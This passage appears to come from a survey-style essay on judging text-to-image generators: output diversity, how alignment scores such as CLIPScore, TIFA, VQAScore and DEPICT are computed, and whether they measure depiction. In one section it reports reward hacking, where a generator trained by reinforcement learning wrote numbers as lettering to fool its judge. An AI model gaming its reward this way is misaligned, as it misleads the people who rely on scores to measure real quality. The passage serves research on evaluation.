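The simplest answer is that each category should appear equally often. GRADE gives its highest score to a perfectly even spread, and DIMCIM also rewards balance. This works reasonably well for men and women, but few people who ask for bananas would want equal numbers of yellow, green and brown ones. The result also depends on the list of categories. GRADE's list of bears contains polar bears, black bears, sloth bears, grizzlies, sun bears and pandas, so an even spread would make one bear in six a sloth bear. Removing sun bears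 from the list would raise the correct share of sloth bears to one in five for the same prompt.

Neither GRADE nor DIMCIM claims that justice or accuracy requires an even mix. Teotia and colleagues left people out of their benchmark because it doesn't address what diversity in pictures of people should be.

A second answer is that the images should match the world. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared several versions of Stable Diffusion with US workforce statistics, using 100 images per occupation from each model. It reports that the models showed too few women by an average of 20.4 to 31.2 percentage points. In occupations associated with women, the average gap reached 45.9 points. Between 97% and 100% of the programmers shown were men.

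Such results are bad by either standard, so they don't help us choose between the two. The standards conflict for jobs in which women are a small minority. A system that drew pilots in proportion to the workforce would show mostly men, and someone who favors equal shares would still object. There are also no real-world statistics for dragons or for princesses at children's parties, and statistics about people vary by country and decade.

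That variation suggests a third answer: match the user's surroundings. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared images from five generators with figures from the German Federal Employment Agency, which makes sense for pictures meant for Germany. Surroundings matter even more for things like breakfasts and banknotes, where a worldwide mix would look strange to almost everyone. But the user may be making a picture for people somewhere else, such as a brochure for Lagos prepared in Berlin. A system that always followed local statistics would also rarely show members of a small minority anyone like themselves.

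Klassert and colleagues also collected users' ratings and found that established measures of bias only partly agreed with them. So a mix of images that scores well on these measures may still look biased to users, or the reverse.

The best mix probably depends on what the images are for. Someone training a classifier for rare cases, for example, needs more purple cars than someone simulating an ordinary street. DefaultShift contains some evidence that the use matters. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize objects in generated images. Selecting images to match the slow model's colors raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the test contained equal numbers of each color. When the colors had their natural frequencies, the gain was only 1.1 points, and the plausible range included no gain.

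### One picture or twenty

Part of the dispute is about what people mean when they ask for a picture, and researchers could test this. They could show people a single image generated for "a boss" and ask whether it satisfies the prompt, then reveal that the system's other 19 images show nearly the same man and ask again. If people still say the first image satisfies the prompt, while calling the system biased or repetitive, that would support the view that faithfulness belongs to single images. If many withdraw their first answer, the case for judging the system's whole output would be much stronger.

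A second group could request all twenty images at once and say beforehand how much variety they expect. They might expect more for a training manual than for a comic with one recurring boss, since readers of the comic need to see the same person in every panel. The labels in GRADE and DefaultShift record shapes and colors, so they don't show how much variety people expect.

On present evidence, the single-image view better explains whether a particular picture satisfies its prompt. The example of the two identical pictures is hard to rebut, and most of the difference between models disappears when prompts name a color. But supporters of the whole-output view are right that a user can't leave a choice open if the system always makes the same one. Surveys could show which choices users want to leave open, but not what share of an image library's pilots should be women, because that also depends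 on what is fair to people who never wrote a prompt.

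## How text-image alignment scores are computed

Most automatic measures of faithfulness take one prompt and one image and return an alignment score, a number meant to measure how well the two match. Researchers use these scores to compare generators, filter training data and reward generators for following prompts during training. These uses involve far more images than people could rate.

Some programs compare the image with the text directly, while others have a vision-language model answer questions about the image. The basic methods date from 2021 to 2024. Newer scores mostly come from fixing these methods or running them on better models.

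### The angle between an image and a text

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks trained together. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web, paired with their captions. The networks learned to produce vectors that point in similar directions for an image and its own caption, and in different directions for mismatched pairs.

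Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a measure of how well a text fits an image. If **c** is the text's vector and **v** is the image's, then:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

The cosine of the angle between the vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues found that cosines in practice mostly lay between 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. The multiplication doesn't change which image scores higher.

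"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" introduced the score to grade captions that software had written for photographs. The score agreed with human graders slightly better than older measures that needed human-written captions for comparison. Other researchers then used it to grade images generated from text. This task is harder because captioning software seldom confuses which object is acting on which, whereas image generators often give the right colors to the wrong objects.

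In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption for an image from two that contain the same words in a different order. Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs such as "eating", and 62% when the captions swapped two objects' attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door".

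"When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words ..." argues that CLIP's training gave it little reason to learn word order. To match a photograph of a grazing horse with its caption, a model only has to notice the words "horse" and "grass", since hardly any other caption contains both. Most of the models tested in the paper could still find the right caption nearly as well when the words in every caption were shuffled.

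The vectors do contain the missing information, however. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on computer-made scenes of simple colored objects. Given a scene and two captions, one with the colors swapped, CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time. Yet a simple classifier given only the image's vector named the color of a particular object with 96% accuracy, and one given only the text's vector made almost no mistakes. Guessing the color would have been right about 12% of the time. Both vectors therefore contain information about which color belongs to which object, but the cosine between them hardly reflects it.

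CLIPScore also has no natural pass mark. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) says that a score of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

### Splitting the prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the cosine with questions about the image. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the language model GPT-3 picked out elements such as the dog, the beach and the word "wet". For each element, it wrote one yes/no question, such as "Is the dog wet?", and one question whose answer was the element itself, such as "Is the dog wet or dry?"

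GPT-3 also wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, with "beach" as the correct answer the first time and "ocean" the second. To catch bad questions, another language model answered each one from the prompt alone, and the program discarded any on which the two models disagreed. A vision-language model then answered the remaining questions by looking at the image. The score is the share of questions it answered as expected:

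TIFA = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*a*ₖ = *e*ₖ]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *a*ₖ is the answer from the image, *e*ₖ is the expected answer, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An image with nine correct answers out of twelve scores 0.75. This is the kind of partial credit that the truth view allows. TIFA's correlation with human ratings was 0.60, and CLIPScore's was 0.33. (These and the later correlations are Spearman's, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

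Counting answers is misleading if several questions test the same thing. Cho and colleagues checked TIFA's questions for 30 prompts and found that only 65% were unique and about a fifth covered more than one fact. Vision-language models also gave contradictory answers, such as that an image had no motorcycle and that the motorcycle was blue.

The Davidsonian Scene Graph, named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, breaks a prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false. A language model turns each statement into a yes/no question and records which questions depend on others. For "a blue motorcycle", the question "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", so the program skips the first if the answer to the second is no. In a test on 30 prompts, 97.5% of the questions were unique and 96.5% covered a single fact.

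Cho and colleagues wanted the questions to cover everything in the prompt and nothing else. This requirement restricts the questions, so it differs from the "all and only" standard for images. A sunset behind the motorcycle doesn't lower the score, because no question mentions the sky. Some questions still can't be answered by looking at the image. For the prompt "A group of giraffes are gathered together in their enclosure", the system produced a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

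### One question about the whole prompt

Splitting a prompt can lose the connections between its parts. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". The Davidsonian method produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" An image with the two moods swapped could get a yes to both.

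Their own method, VQAScore, keeps the prompt *y* in one piece. It inserts the prompt into a fixed question, *q*(*y*), such as "Does this figure show 'The moon is over the cow'?", and gives this question and the image *x* to a vision-language model. The score is the probability the model assigns to answering yes:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | *x*, *q*(*y*))

Two images can both get the answer "yes" but have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, so the program can still rank them.

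Lin and colleagues also trained a model for this task, CLIP-FlanT5, in which the question can affect how the model processes the image. In many similar models, the image comes before the question, so the question can't change how the image is encoded.

Researchers have tested alignment scores on Winoground, a set of 400 puzzles. Each puzzle has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and a score passes only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. People passed 85.5% of the puzzles, and random guessing would pass 16.7%. CLIPScore passed 7.8%, which is worse than guessing, presumably because it tends to favor the same image for both captions. VQAScore passed 75.5% when researchers at the company Sword Health later ran it on Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model.

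### Scores learned from people's choices

A model can also learn to predict which of two images people will prefer. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each image a score *r* and assumes that:

P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))

If two images have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the recorded choices. PickScore was trained this way on about 500,000 comparisons, and HPSv3 on about a million. ImageReward was trained on experts' rankings.

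HPSv3, ImageReward and PickScore are trained on people's choices between images. People often choose the prettier image, so these scores mix beauty with faithfulness. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), Ban, Xie and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only to raise its HPSv3 score. That score rose by 33%, while the generator's score on a checklist of the prompts' requirements fell by about 14%. ImageReward and PickScore did no better than guessing on Winoground.

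Some newer evaluators learn from more specific judgments. Li and colleagues' model, trained on art graduates' ratings, scores 56 aspects of each image, and its rankings have a correlation of 0.92 with those of experts. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) used no human ratings. Instead, a large vision-language model wrote and answered questions about generated images, and a much smaller model learned to imitate it from 250,000 examples.

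### Answering each question twice

TIFA compares each answer about the image with one derived from the prompt. Later question-based scores simplified this by treating "yes" as the correct answer to every question. If the prompt is "a kitchen with no people" and the question is "Are there people in the kitchen?", an image that follows the prompt then loses points because the answer is "no".

Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, dropped this assumption in October 2026. Their score needs no training of its own and can use any suitable vision-language model. It works in six steps:

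1. The model reads the prompt and writes yes/no questions about it.
2. The model answers each question from the image. Let *v*ₖ be the probability of yes and *v*′ₖ the probability of no.
3. The model answers the same questions from the prompt alone, without the image. Let *t*ₖ and *t*′ₖ be these probabilities of yes and no.
4. The program calculates how likely the two answers are to agree: *a*ₖ = *v*ₖ*t*ₖ + *v*′ₖ*t*′ₖ.
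5. It gives each question a weight, *w*ₖ = |*t*ₖ − *t*′ₖ|, and averages the agreements: *S* = Σ*w*ₖ*a*ₖ / Σ*w*ₖ. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
6. It averages *S* with the whole-prompt score, VQAScore, to get the final result.

The agreement formula has one term for when both answers are yes and another for when both are no, so a correct no counts as much as a correct yes. Each question's weight is close to 1 if the prompt clearly settles the question and 0 if yes and no are equally likely. When they are equally likely, the agreement can't be more than about 0.5 for any image, so without the weight the question would only pull every score toward the middle.

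The instructions for step 3 tell the model to answer "what that correct image should show", even where the prompt doesn't spell it out. For "a monkey cutting a cake", the model could therefore answer that the image should show a knife. Details classified as required or implied should get a confident yes, excluded details a confident no, and open details neither.

### A red ball and no cat

Suppose the prompt is "a red ball on a table, no cat", and the image shows a red ball on a wooden table with no cat. The probabilities below are invented, and those for "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

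| Question | Yes, from the prompt | Yes, from the image | Agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the ball red? | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Is there a cat? | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Is the table wooden? | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

For the cat, the agreement is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, nearly all of which comes from the two answers of no. The prompt doesn't mention what the table is made of, but the model leans slightly toward wood, so this question keeps a small weight. The weighted average is:

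*S* = (0.90 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.54) / 1.90 = 0.84

A rule that always treats yes as the correct answer averages the image probabilities in the middle column and gives 0.63. The difference matters more when there are other images to compare. In this example, the probability that the table is wooden falls to 0.10 if the table is glass, and the probability of a cat rises to 0.90 if one is sitting on the table.

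| Image | Always expecting yes | Agreement without weights | Agreement with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden table, no cat | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Glass table, no cat | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Wooden table, cat | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The always-yes rule gives its highest score to the only image that breaks the instruction and penalizes the glass table, which the prompt allows. The agreement rule ranks the cat image last, and with the weights, the table's material has little effect on the score. If the first image scored 0.80 on the whole-prompt question, its final DEPICT score would be 0.82.

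In practice, DEPICT would rarely ask about the wood, because Ramos and colleagues instruct the question writer to check the things a prompt names and the claims it makes about them. An image is free to fill in details the prompt leaves open mainly because the questions rarely cover them. With Qwen3.5-27B, the prompt left at most 1.4% of the questions undecided on any of the five benchmarks, so the weights have little effect. Across 11 models and the five benchmarks, the weights improved results by an average of 0.25 points out of 100, and with Qwen3.5-27B they made the full score slightly worse on average.

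### How closely the scores follow human ratings

Ramos and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings on three collections of generated images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) has 1,600 prompts from professional designers, half of which require skills such as counting, comparison or negation. TIFA160 has five images for each of 160 prompts. RichHF's test set has 955 images, with human ratings of how far each departs from its prompt. The table shows the correlations and the model used to compute each score. Some figures for the older and trained scores come from earlier publications that used the same procedure.

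| Score | Model behind it | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| PickScore | CLIP-H | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.275 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DynEval | Qwen3-VL-4B, with further training | 0.595 | 0.802 | 0.546 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
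| Davidsonian Scene Graph | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 |
| Always expecting yes | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Much of the progress comes from better models. On GenAI-Bench, replacing VQAScore's original 2024 model with Qwen3.5-27B raised its correlation by 0.145, whereas switching from VQAScore to DEPICT on the same model added only 0.022. That smaller gain is statistically clear, but DEPICT's lead over the best alternative on the other two collections could be due to chance. DynEval still does best on TIFA160.

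DEPICT's whole-prompt score and its weighted questions make different mistakes. On GenAI-Bench with Qwen3.5-27B, they ranked the two images differently in 19% of the pairs. In those pairs, the whole-prompt score gave the higher score to the image people preferred 53% of the time, compared with 47% for the weighted questions and 60% for the average of the two. The extra questions make DEPICT slower. On one Nvidia B300 chip, it took about half a second per image, compared with a tenth of a second for VQAScore.

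The agreement rule matters much more for negation. Ramos and colleagues tested this on NegBench, which pairs each of 5,914 photographs with one correct caption and three wrong ones. With Qwen3.5-27B and the same questions throughout, the always-yes rule chose the correct caption 19.1% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Counting only cases where both answers were yes raised this to 66.4%, and also counting matching answers of no raised it to at least 88.0% (88.3% with the weights).

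VQAScore reached 84.7% with the same model, because its single question includes the caption's "no" or "not". The full DEPICT score, which includes VQAScore, reached 86.9%.

These are real photographs, so the result doesn't directly show how well the rule grades generated images. But the pattern is similar on the GenAI-Bench prompts that involve negation, where the always-yes rule's correlation with human ratings was only 0.062, compared with 0.534 for VQAScore and 0.601 for DEPICT. The weakness is easy to miss on ordinary benchmarks because so few of their questions have "no" as the correct answer. The share was at most 4% on the other four collections, but 87% for NegBench's purely negative captions.

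The agreement rule can't correct a model's mistakes about the image. For one photograph, the right caption stated that no bottle was shown. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered from the caption that there was no bottle, but answered from the photograph that there was one, so DEPICT ranked the right caption third out of four. Ramos and colleagues also warn that because the same model gives both answers, they may agree only because they share a false assumption. Using a different model for each answer would reduce this risk but cost more.

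### Instructions for the question writer

A question-based score depends on which questions are used. Ban and colleagues built *Arena-T2I Hard* from 310 long requests that people had submitted to a public website for comparing generators. Gemini 3 Pro split each request into an average of about 30 questions. Its instructions were to check one visual attribute per question, cover every important detail, and never ask about things "not mentioned or implied by the prompt". If a prompt includes a monkey's knife but doesn't indicate what the table is made of, the last rule allows a question about the knife but not "Is the table wooden?"

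The score is the share of questions answered "yes". As in the Davidsonian method, questions can depend on others, so if an object is missing, every question about its properties counts as a "no".

Ban and colleagues' instructions allow questions about style, while Ramos and colleagues' forbid questions about style or mood because they want every answer to be plainly visible. So if a user requests a woodcut, DEPICT can check that the image is one only through its question about the whole prompt.

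The expected answer to every question in Ban and colleagues' checklist is still yes, and their instructions don't cover exclusions. For the prompt about the boss, the checklist works as intended if the question is "Is the room free of dogs?" but not if it is "Is there a dog in the room?" Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of figurative language by using multiple-choice questions that people have checked.

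A checklist also needs a model that answers no when an image fails an item. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images and compared several models' answers with that person's. Gemini 3 Flash was right 93.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. An older model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered yes too often and recognized only about half of the failures.

When GPT-5.4 replaced the original question writer, it wrote more questions and all 11 generators scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower, but none moved more than one place in the overall ranking. The two checklists agreed less well on how the generators compared on individual prompts, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.67. The choice of questions therefore matters more when checking a single image than when ranking generators over hundreds of prompts.

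## Whether alignment scores measure depiction

An alignment score may follow human ratings because it responds to what an image depicts, or because it responds to something that usually accompanies depiction, such as the presence of the things the prompt names. Agreement with human ratings alone therefore doesn't show that the score measures depiction. Similarly, a teacher who graded essays by length would agree fairly well with other teachers if the longer essays in the class were usually better, but would still give a high grade to a long, bad essay.

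Ordinary images can't be used to separate these explanations, because an image made for "a dog on a beach" that contains a dog and a beach nearly always depicts a dog on a beach. The choice of test images therefore matters a great deal. Wiles and colleagues undertook their study partly because nobody had systematically measured how prompts, ratings and tasks affect the assessment of scores. The most useful test images are those in which either depiction or its usual accompaniments are present without the other.

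### Images that contain the words

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues showed that written words could mislead CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, although anyone who looks at the photograph still sees an apple.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, found that a generator could learn to exploit this weakness. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and another program set the reward by comparing the description with the prompt. This worked for many prompts. The original generator never managed to depict "a dolphin riding a bike", but images for such prompts improved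 after training on many combinations of animals and activities.

But when the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated lettering like this as evidence of the requested number.

LLaVA described the images without comparing them with a prompt. This is the stricter of the two ways to ask people what they see, but it didn't help here because LLaVA's descriptions didn't distinguish text about six turtles from a picture of six turtles.

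Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although nobody had asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have learned such scenes mainly from illustrations, or that LLaVA may recognize the contents of simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily. If the second explanation is right, LLaVA's limitations affected the images' style, which the prompts had left open.

Mistakes like these matter more when a score is used to train a generator than when it is only used to compare finished ones. If lettering wrongly raises the score of one image in a thousand, it barely changes a generator's average. But training makes high-scoring images more common, whatever the reason for their scores, so a rare mistake can become common.

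The white sheet with the prompt about the boss written on it is an extreme version of the turtle image. A score that is sensitive to written words could be very high for it. Suppose a judge correctly answers four questions, about the boss, the desk, the reading and the dog. The sheet fails the first three and passes the fourth because it shows no dog, so it scores 0.25. A blank sheet would get the same score, as it should if the score measures depiction, because neither sheet shows a boss.

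Some newer systems use separate tools for objects and lettering. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks an image against a list of requirements, then edits it or generates a new one if it fails. An object detector looks for the objects, and a different tool reads any lettering the prompt requests. The word "boss" on a sheet therefore can't count as a boss unless the detector mistakes the word for the object. The system checks exclusions by requiring that the detector find no forbidden objects, so it could wrongly reject the image with a framed photograph of a spaniel.

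The vision-language models of late 2026 are far better than LLaVA was in 2023, and they may have no trouble telling a picture of turtles from the written word "turtles". High agreement with human ratings on the usual benchmarks can't confirm this, because generators seldom write out the prompt in the image instead of depicting it.

### Pairs in which the worse image scores higher

Huang and colleagues, who studied over-realization, also tested whether existing scores detect it. Their most informative test used pairs of images that the same open generator made from the same prompt with different random noise. In each pair, only one image over-realized something the prompt mentioned, so a score that measures faithfulness should be higher for the other image.

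The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the over-realized image got the higher score. A metric that ignored over-realization would be near 50%, and a perfect one would be at 0%. HPSv2 is an earlier version of HPSv3, and the language-model judge is Claude Opus 5, which rated how well each image matched its prompt.

| Score | All pairs | Existence-canceling | Mental-state | Figurative | Perspectival |
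|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 64 | 75 | 56 | 60 | 38 |
| PickScore | 66 | 72 | 67 | 60 | 50 |
| HPSv2 | 65 | 65 | 72 | 70 | 38 |
| VQAScore | 33 | 5 | 67 | 75 | 50 |
| Language-model judge | 12 | 0 | 27 | 33 | 17 |

Even allowing for an uncertainty of 8 to 13 points either way in the overall figures, CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 tend to favor the wrong image. When the request is for a bathroom with no horse, CLIPScore usually gives the higher score to the bathroom with a horse. VQAScore nearly always gets negation right but does badly with beliefs and comparisons.

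CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 score over-realized images higher mainly when the over-realization spoils the scene. In pairs with a disruptive image, they scored that image higher 69% to 72% of the time. When the over-realization was silent, like a tiger on a team's emblem, they scored it higher 44% to 50% of the time. That near-even split is easier to defend, since the emblem arguably doesn't violate the instruction.

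The mistakes also affect how generators compare. Ideogram over-realized least of the eight systems overall, yet it had the lowest average CLIPScore in all four families of prompts. Qwen-Image over-realized most, and its CLIPScore was highest or tied for highest in three of the four.

Some of the low scores for correct images are reasonable, though. For the prompt about the woman who imagines her dead friend on the next train, an image of a woman waiting alone counts as correct, but nothing in it shows what she is imagining. On mental-state prompts, VQAScore averaged 0.59 for images that left out the imagined thing and 0.81 for images that showed it acceptably, for instance in a thought bubble. A judge could reasonably rank them in that order. But disruptive images, such as one where the friend is standing on the platform, averaged 0.71, and they should not have scored higher than images that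 left the imagined thing out.

The language-model judge did much better, but its test was less independent than those of the other scores because the same model, Claude Opus 5, had also labeled the images as over-realized or correct. Its result therefore partly measures how consistent the model is with its own labels. Human annotators had agreed reasonably well with those labels, so this consistency is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Even so, when Huang and colleagues compared average ratings, the judge rated images that left out the unwanted thing above both kinds of over-realized image in only three of the four families. The exception was mental-state prompts, where images that left it out averaged 6.6 out of 10 and silent over-realized images averaged 6.7.

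Ratings from a second judge, GPT-5.2, correlated closely with the first judge's for negation (0.90) but less so for the other families (0.56 to 0.62), so even the judges that handle these prompts best are not yet interchangeable.

### When the images are newer than the judge

An image can also get a failing score even when it plainly depicts what the prompt requested. *GenEval* introduced a benchmark in 2023 and reported strong agreement with human judgments. The benchmark uses an object detector to find the things named in a prompt, CLIP to identify their colors, and the detected objects' coordinates to work out their positions.

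In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the agreement had lasted. They generated images for all 553 GenEval prompts with eight systems, and repeated this with rewritten prompts for six of the systems. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations. Judges answered separately whether the image matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, to discourage them from marking an image down for ugliness. All three agreed on 85.1% of the images.

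These are some of the results without rewriting, as percentages of images judged correct:

| Generator | GenEval's detector | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The detector ranked Gemini's images below those from Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked them first. With rewritten prompts, Gemini's scores rose to 82.1 with the detector and 96.7 with human raters. The benchmark can hardly measure further progress when people already rate the images that highly, although its own scores suggest plenty of room for improvement. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) therefore warns that a GenEval score below 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a generator has misunderstood its prompts.

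Kamath and colleagues blame the detector's training data, COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. In one of their examples, the detector recognizes the table in an image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but mislabels a table in an image from Bagel as a bench. The rule for positions causes other errors. A suitcase under a table overlaps the table in the picture, so the rule may not count it as under the table.

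Automatic correction can make such errors worse. *LEDGE* (2026) converts GenEval's reasons for failing an image into instructions for an image editor. If the prompt calls for four handbags and the detector finds two, the editor is told to add two more. If the image already had four and the detector missed two, following the instruction would make a correct image incorrect. *LEDGE* acknowledges that its instructions inherit the evaluator's mistakes, and uses the instructions only for analysis.

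GenEval can also be too lenient. According to *LEDGE*, it penalizes extra objects only for prompts about counting. An image of three dogs and a cat could therefore pass when the prompt asks for a dog and a cat, though most people who wrote that prompt would expect one dog.

Replacing the detector with a vision-language model helps, but these models can also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of Alibaba's Qwen-VL, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version's scores matched human judgments well for images from generators that predated it, but less and less closely for images from newer ones.

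Their replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with 3 to 10 requirements each, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Its score, Soft-TIFA, uses one question per requirement and averages the model's probabilities of the correct answers. Its agreement with human judgments declined less as the generators got newer, possibly because the answer to a question about one sheep depends less on the look of the whole picture. The best version of Soft-TIFA ranked an image that people had judged correct above one they had judged incorrect 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore.

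That version uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the *N* probabilities together and takes the *N*th root. The score separates good images from bad ones well, but it doesn't measure the share of images that satisfy their prompts. Suppose an image clearly meets nine requirements (0.99 each) and clearly fails the tenth (0.01). It scores about 0.63, even though it doesn't satisfy the prompt. This probably helps explain why Gemini scored 44.6 out of 100, although people found that only 31.0% of its images met every requirement.

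### A vision-language model in place of a viewer

The best defense of these scores draws on recognition theories of depiction, which explain what a picture shows by what it enables people to recognize. If these theories are right, the output of a machine that recognizes dogs in pictures might indicate whether a picture depicts one. Wollheim would object that a machine doesn't have the experience of seeing a dog in a surface. But a device can measure something about an experience without having it, as a light meter can reliably indicate how bright a room will look without seeing anything.

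The ageing of GenEval fits this defense well. On Lopes's account, people's ability to recognize things in pictures depends on the style. A detector trained on COCO is similarly limited on images from newer generators. The remedy is a judge that recognizes things in more kinds of picture, as newer models generally do. On GenAI-Bench, Ramos and colleagues improved VQAScore's agreement with human ratings much more by replacing its underlying model than by changing the scoring method, although one of the newer models did worse than the original on TIFA160.

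Good judge models now also match people's overall acceptance rate on negated prompts, which used to be a well-known weakness. Elfatairy and colleagues had people and models judge 600 images made from such prompts. People accepted 34.3% of them, and Qwen3-VL-32B accepted 33.5%. An older model, mPLUG, accepted only 8.8%, which would have made the generators seem far worse than they were.

Qwen3-VL-32B matches people almost perfectly on average because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. It passed 32 images that people rejected and failed 37 that they accepted, so it was wrong about 69 of the 600. A judge like this is accurate enough to estimate how often a generator handles negation, but its verdict on any particular image would be wrong about one time in nine.

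Vision-language models can also answer from learned associations instead of from the image. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) tested models on pictures that contradict those associations. In one case, a model identified the city in a picture as Beijing but rejected that answer because the picture contained the Eiffel Tower, which it associated with Paris. Users often ask for generated images of unlikely scenes like this. A judge that substitutes a more likely scene could fail an image that shows exactly what the user requested.

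People's expectations also influence what they see, but people usually have no difficulty with a picture of the Eiffel Tower in Beijing. To stand in for viewers, a model would have to make mistakes similar to theirs, not just be right about as often.

Actions seem particularly difficult to check. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol re-examine 1,000 decisions by their system's checker. When the checker marked a requirement as satisfied, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed 91.7% of the time. But the checker identified only 61.8% of the requirements that were satisfied, and only 36.7% of those about actions and who was doing what. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol may also have made mistakes. The checker would often fail to confirm a requirement like the boss reading her letter.

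The same study gives a reason to check whether people can see a difference in the images when a score improves. On 200 varied prompts from the DrawBench benchmark, the system raised the average VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. Mun and colleagues then showed people 800 pairs of images, each comparing their system with one of four alternatives, including the unaided generator. Three people judged each pair without knowing which system had made which image. They chose the new system's image as the better match 46.7% to 54.1% of the time, depending on the alternative, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

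The improvement may still be real, because people comparing two images may overlook a missing detail. But a developer who saw only the rise in VQAScore would have expected a clearer preference.

One precaution is to have a second model answer the same questions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does this for GenEval 2, using InternVL3.5-38B alongside the official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. If a generator's score rises with both judges, the generator probably hasn't just learned the quirks of one. The study also uses InternVL to check every image for visual styles that the prompt didn't request, which might have caught the drift toward cartoons in the 2023 experiment. Two judges can still miss the same errors, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

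### What a valid score would have to measure

On the viewers' view, an alignment score estimates what suitable people would see in an image, and it is valid to the extent that the estimate is right. The evidence that these estimates are right is good for prompts that ask for familiar objects and colors, and weaker for prompts that ask for actions, hidden things and unusual scenes. The white sheet should score no higher than a blank one, because people don't see a boss in either.

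The truth view requires more than recognition, because the description has to be true in every scene compatible with the image. That can depend on details a glance would miss, such as which side of the letter has writing on it. Question-based scores suit this view because they can test such details one at a time, which CLIPScore's single comparison can't do. But the answers still depend on a model recognizing the image's contents, so the score will be wrong whenever the model misrecognizes them. The sheet tests whether the model keeps the scene separate from any text in it, because the words describe a boss but the scene contains only lettering.

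If the user's intention determines whether an image satisfies a prompt, even a judge that reads images perfectly could give the wrong verdict. A game designer who types "boss" and means a horned monster will reject an image of a woman in a gray suit, however high its score. No calculation from the prompt and the image alone can correct this, because neither contains what the designer meant. A score could still be valid for users who use words in their ordinary sense, and it could account for other users' intentions if they explained them to the judge.

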